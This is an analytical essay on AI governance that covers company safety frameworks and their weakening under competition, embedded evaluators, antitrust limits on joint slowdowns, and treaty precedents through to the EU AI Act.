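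In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to let it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against what competitors do, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Companies could each relax their rules a little in response to one another and end up with standards that none of them chose.

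Anthropic, which had the highest score in that study, weakened its framework in February 2026. It had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough. Under the new version, it would delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors went ahead.

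Kaplan's reason is the logic of the assurance game, since a set of separate promises gives no company any assurance about the others.

### Whether a framework changed a release

Frameworks have changed how companies release models. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with the stricter safeguards that its framework required in such a case. This is what an if-then commitment is meant to achieve, though a cautious company might have added the safeguards without one.

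Evidence that a framework has stopped a release altogether is harder to find. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord. Rugaber and colleagues report that Sam Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", but not that a threshold in OpenAI's framework forced the decision. Lawsuits over the summer's attacks, pressure from Washington or ordinary caution could each explain it. Companies may also have shelved models without announcing it.

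Other evidence about OpenAI points the opposite way. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a *New York Times* report that the company ignored staff warnings about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing of models, and the company did not carry out suitable security checks. OpenAI had the best score in the study by Wang and colleagues, which covered the period to the end of 2024, so publishing good documents evidently does not guarantee careful decisions under commercial pressure.

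### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers can only score what companies publish. In late 2026 two companies began to let some of them see more.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it would give six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

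In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators could answer questions that the scoring studies could not, such as whether the company protects its weights or follows its own framework when a launch is due. The limits on publication matter most because they can delay the evaluators' findings. If a company releases a model in March and the report comes out in June, it can embarrass the company but comes too late to help people decide whether to use the model. If evaluators had the right to publish a one-line warning immediately and the details later, they could give useful notice while still protecting most secrets.

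The comparison with bank examiners is also generous, for the reason Karpf gave. METR has access only because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic would face no penalty for withdrawing the invitation.

The two companies may be able to count these arrangements towards the White House accord, which allows an "auditor or evaluator". If so, the first deadline would require little new from them. Rugaber and colleagues note more generally that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to take them.

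### The antitrust suit

Companies unwilling to slow down alone could try to agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

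The law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, since customers then pay more or get less. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not an agreement by themselves. If the subscribers do show one, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would endanger the public. A private plaintiff who wins such a case can recover three times the damage.

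*Example: three ways to delay a model*

Suppose three developers each fear that their next model could help someone make a virus.

1. Each decides separately to wait until its own tests are finished, and publishes that rule. This is the Seoul approach, and it carries little legal risk because nobody has agreed on anything.
2. The three agree that none of them will release a model before June. This gives each the assurance it wants, but a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output.
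3. The three ask Congress to ban such releases until June. The law generally protects companies that lobby, even for a rule that would reduce competition, and a statute would bind a fourth developer too.

The suit therefore discourages the kind of pledge that would best solve Kaplan's problem. The legal risk alone may deter companies, since their lawyers can advise against a joint commitment long before any court rules. The risk also affects the White House accord, signed 11 days later, under which the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Shared testing standards are fairly safe legally, but a shared limit on the speed of development would not be, and the president's signature does not exempt the companies from competition law.

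Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with ordinary cooperation, such as sharing warnings about attacks, but it would probably not make companies confident enough to agree on a slowdown.

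### A trial run for law or a way to avoid it

Supporters of pledges see them as an early stage of regulation, in which companies try out a measure and officials learn what works before lawmakers make it compulsory. The wording of the pledges supports this view. The companies that signed in 2023 intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and the 2026 accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start".

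Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and 16 months later California's SB 53 required the largest developers to do so. Legislators could require these frameworks knowing that companies were able to write them.

On a sceptical reading, a pledge relieves the pressure to pass a law, as a vague declaration between governments could. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

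The history of lobbying strongly supports this reading. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it within months of promising in Seoul not to deploy models whose risks they could not reduce. However, the bill had many other provisions, and the companies also had other objections, including that such rules should be left to the federal government.

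In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal would have let a voluntary agreement take the place of a state law. In the same month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national framework in place of separate state rules. A year later, Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

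Companies have influenced the voluntary measures too. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department examine models before release. The order on model reviews that Trump signed in June set a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as the industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for these reviews.

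The companies differ on how much regulation they want. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Amodei now asks for federal legislation that goes well beyond the accord. The pledges also did not prevent California, New York and Illinois from passing laws, but those laws include only part of what companies had promised. California lets developers choose their own thresholds, so the Seoul promise to stop is legally binding there only to the extent that a company repeats it in its own framework.

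California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies an incentive to make less precise promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, but a company that promises to halt at a precise threshold takes on a legal risk it could avoid by promising only to "consider" halting. Lawmakers who want to turn pledges into law would have to set some minimum content themselves, or the law may make the promises vaguer.

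The federal government has moved slightly beyond letting companies police themselves, though without a statute. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the White House task force overseeing the accord told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". After the export controls of June, companies had some reason to take this warning seriously. But LaCasse reports that the consequences for a company that missed the accord's deadlines are unknown.

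Democrats will control the Congress that meets in January 2027, which will make it easier to tell which of the two readings is right. Its members could introduce a bill containing only the accord's four layers and a penalty for ignoring them. The six companies have already agreed to those layers, so any company that lobbied against the bill would have to explain why it opposed making them enforceable.

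## Do shared principles grow into binding rules?

A legislature can make a company's promise binding by passing a statute, but an international principle binds only the governments that accept it as a duty. Gradualists expect enough governments to accept such duties for AI, as they have for some other dangerous technologies. However, some principles for those technologies have remained non-binding for decades.

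### What high compliance can hide

An agreement is deep if it requires states to do much that they would not otherwise do. Deeper agreements may attract fewer members, because the governments that would have to change the most have the strongest reason to stay out.

By the early 1990s, many scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties, even though few treaties include serious penalties. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended advice and technical help over punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only show that the treaties require little.

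They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at their concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties require little.

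Downs and colleagues use a model of a trade deal to explain why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, but each would gain by breaking the deal while the other keeps it. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

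From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to reduce oil pollution from tankers by limiting how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. Then governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port. Officials could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. A rule about large AI data centres has a similar advantage over a rule about how people use a model, because inspectors know where to look.

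### Replies to the argument

In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) accepts that compliance with a treaty can mean little. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas close to what the industry wanted to catch, so whalers had little trouble complying. But he adds that a treaty with a poor compliance record can still do a lot of good.

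*Example: two compliance records*

A hypothetical treaty among ten countries requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which nine of the ten already require. All ten comply, but only one has to change its law to do so. A second treaty, among ten other countries, requires yearly independent audits, which none of them require yet. Only six comply, but all six have to change their laws.

Downs and colleagues left open whether depth discourages states from joining a treaty. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Treaties with specific duties attracted fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes both attracted more members. The researchers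 conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get wide membership.

That is encouraging for an AI agreement that combines a reporting duty with the assistance the G77 wants. But Bernauer and colleagues could study only completed treaties, and they acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce one. Their sample also includes no arms control treaties, where governments have more to fear from a rival that cheats.

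### Ozone: two years from aim to limits

Governments accepted a general duty to protect the ozone layer in the Vienna Convention of March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Scientists had not yet proved that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were the cause. But the loss had now been measured, not just forecast, and in September 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol.

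The largest producer of CFCs, the American company DuPont, had opposed limits on them but backed international limits in 1986. It faced possible American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors, and it was well placed to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also barred members from importing the chemicals from countries that stayed out, so producers in those countries would lose customers.

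Downs and colleagues consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts and noting that most of the reductions came before ratification. This is a reasonable judgement of the 1987 text, but governments kept tightening its limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. If members cannot reach consensus on tightening an existing limit, a two-thirds majority can tighten it for everyone. Every UN member has since joined.

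The ozone agreements are therefore the gradualists' strongest example, though even the first ozone protocol set numerical limits, deadlines and penalties for countries that stayed out. As with ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few leading producers, and some of them would prefer one set of rules to many. The main difference is that refrigerators work about as well with a substitute gas, but nobody yet sells a substitute for frontier models that has all their abilities and none of their dangers.

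### Missiles: a rule that rivals could inspect

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. The first American–Soviet arms limits required little of either side. Downs and colleagues point out that the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and that SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%.

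The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and visited at short notice. For 13 years they also stood watch outside one missile plant in each country.

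Two changes made this possible. From late 1983, new American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, so the Soviet Union had something to gain from a deal. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, then accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had treated as spying. Once he did, the United States narrowed its demands for access, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights at American defence plants.

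Downs and colleagues class the INF Treaty as deep, but they doubt that it proves much about treaties without formal penalties. The Soviet system was changing so fast that nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the treaty. Each side could also punish cheating by building missiles again. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty collapsed in August 2019.

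The INF Treaty resembles a possible AI deal between the United States and China, because it required two rivals that distrusted each other, the United States and the Soviet Union, to limit their own weapons and accept inspections. But missiles are easier to count than AI models, which their owners can copy in minutes. Restricting AI could also lose a country customers, while scrapping missiles did not.

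### Biological weapons: a ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972 was binding from the start, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992.

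Negotiations on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, with declarations and site visits, began in 1995, and by 2001 the chair had a complete draft. In July the United States rejected it, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Even after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, Washington tried in December to end the negotiators' mandate, and the convention's members suspended their conference. They have never agreed on a protocol, though in 2022 they created a working group that can reconsider verification.

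The ban may have discouraged some programmes, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

The convention is the closest precedent for a ban on misusing published AI models, which also need little equipment and have peaceful uses. The objections the United States raised in 2001 would apply almost unchanged to inspections of a frontier AI company by foreign inspectors.

### Autonomous weapons: twelve years of talks

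Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes how the talks began with three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, followed by the creation of a formal expert group. In 2019 members adopted 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026.

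That year, governments asked the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Support for using the draft in negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. During the CCW's review conference that November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported still wider support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) puts it more cautiously, saying that the 98 support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

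The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so one objection can outweigh any majority. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the last two days of the conference. The account favours a treaty, but its details are specific:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
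- On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- At about two on Saturday morning, it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

At the end of 2026 there was therefore no treaty on autonomous weapons and no mandate to negotiate one. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and governments will decide its legal form afterwards. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this outcome a "significant step forward", as Jurist reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC (2026)).

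The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's position was that the experts' work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. These positions complicate the gradualist view that shared principles grow into binding rules, because a government that opposes a binding instrument can take part in the early steps while making sure that they don't lead to one.

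A consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. The CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before the weapons were widely used, because few armed forces thought they needed them. Governments can also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty.

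This history deserves more weight than the ozone case because it involves the same technology as the wider AI talks and many of the same governments. But it concerns weapons that armed forces want to use, so a duty to warn a foreign government about a civilian AI agent should meet less resistance.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

On 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first general treaty on AI for signature. Governments that join this Framework Convention must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply principles such as transparency, accountability and reliability, provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and assess and reduce risks. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the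 convention does not ban any.

The convention's duties apply directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act.

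Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. The attack on Hugging Face began with a private company testing an unreleased frontier model, and such testing could therefore fall outside much of the convention.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and nobody else had done so by late October.

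The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. A waiting period of more than three months follows the fifth ratification, so the convention cannot enter into force before February 2027. It opened for signature more than two years ago and does not yet bind anyone. Governments have been slow to ratify it despite its vague duties, although the EU's single ratification covers 27 countries.

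### From the OECD's words to the EU's AI Act

The EU has taken AI principles much further towards enforceable duties. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the one the OECD adopted in November 2023. The Council of Europe's convention uses nearly the same definition. But many of the principles behind the Act come from an EU expert group, which published its list in April 2019, a month before the OECD's.

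The machinery for applying them came mostly from European product safety law. The EU already had procedures for testing lifts, toys and medical devices, and lawmakers adapted them to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The familiar principles became instructions for the companies that build these systems:

- **Transparency:** provide instructions that explain what the system can do and where it fails.
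- **Human oversight:** design it so that a person can override or stop it.
- **Accountability:** keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and run a quality management system.
- **Robustness:** meet suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken them, according to Chatham House.

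Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale in August 2025 into compliance.

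The Act does not specify how developers should do all this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, two months late. A developer that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The code sets a deadline for a first incident report that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
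- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

| Blank | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act and code: incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Governments that ratify it | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What triggers the duty? | AI activities that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | A serious incident |
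| What must they do? | Take measures that apply its principles | Report the incident and any corrective measures |
| By when? | A first report on their measures within two years of joining | 2 to 15 days under the code; "without undue delay" under the Act |
| Who checks? | A conference of the parties | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

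Chatham House calls the code "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it is not binding. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the Act's duties bind both companies, and a company that rejects the code has to show in some other way that it complies.

### How the EU softened its rules

In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw a separate proposal to help people sue over harm from AI. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The later proposal left the duties for general-purpose models largely intact.

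Chatham House attributes the EU's wider retreat to pressure from industry, worry about economic growth and fear of an American backlash. It also notes that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. No single EU government could veto the Act, which made it easier to pass than a treaty. Lawmakers can relax it by the same majority, so a binding rule depends on continued political support.

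### Whether other countries copied the EU

The "Brussels effect" occurs when other countries copy EU rules, or when companies follow them worldwide because that is simpler than making two versions of a product. Chatham House concludes that this has not yet happened for AI. Critics complain that the EU regulates an industry in which it has few leading companies, and some governments have preferred to deal directly with the United States or China.

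Canada's AI bill died in Parliament in January 2025, and the AI law Japan passed that May contains no penalties. South Korea and Vietnam, however, have both passed laws that, like the EU's, put heavier duties on riskier systems. South Korea's took effect in January 2026, with maximum fines of 30 million won (about $20,000). Chatham House's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong, but neither of the two leading AI powers has adopted anything like the whole EU Act.

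Companies may spread the rules further than governments do. A developer that has to write a safety report for the EU's AI Office can give the same report to another regulator with little extra work, but it can also avoid the requirement by keeping a model out of Europe.

### What helped principles become duties

| Condition | Ozone, 1987 | INF missiles, 1987 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
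|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main players could accept the cost | Yes, with substitutes | Yes | Mostly | Not the United States | Not the United States or Russia |
| Others could check compliance | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Cheating or staying out had a price | Lost trade | The other side could rearm | Fines and lost sales | None in force | None agreed |
| Willing governments could go ahead | Yes | Yes, both were willing | Yes, by majority | No | Not in the CCW |

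All four conditions were at least partly present in the three cases where principles became working duties, but three cases are too few to prove that each condition is necessary. A shock also helped in the ozone case and in the EU, but the anthrax letters did not save the biological weapons protocol. A crisis therefore may not break the deadlock on AI, even though some gradualists expect it to.

The first two conditions largely hold for AI incident reports, which the EU and several American states already require. They do not yet hold for a cap on training, which would cost the leading companies far more and be harder to check.

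The third condition is mostly missing between countries, because a government loses nothing by ignoring a summit declaration or refusing to sign one. Companies that sell abroad could lose sales, however, if countries with large markets bought only models whose developers report incidents. The Montreal Protocol's members did something similar when they refused to buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty.

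As for the fourth condition, the main global forums usually seek a text that every major government will accept, which gives the United States and China great influence over the wording. A smaller group of governments could write an incident-reporting agreement without them and let them join later, but its value would be limited until the United States joined.
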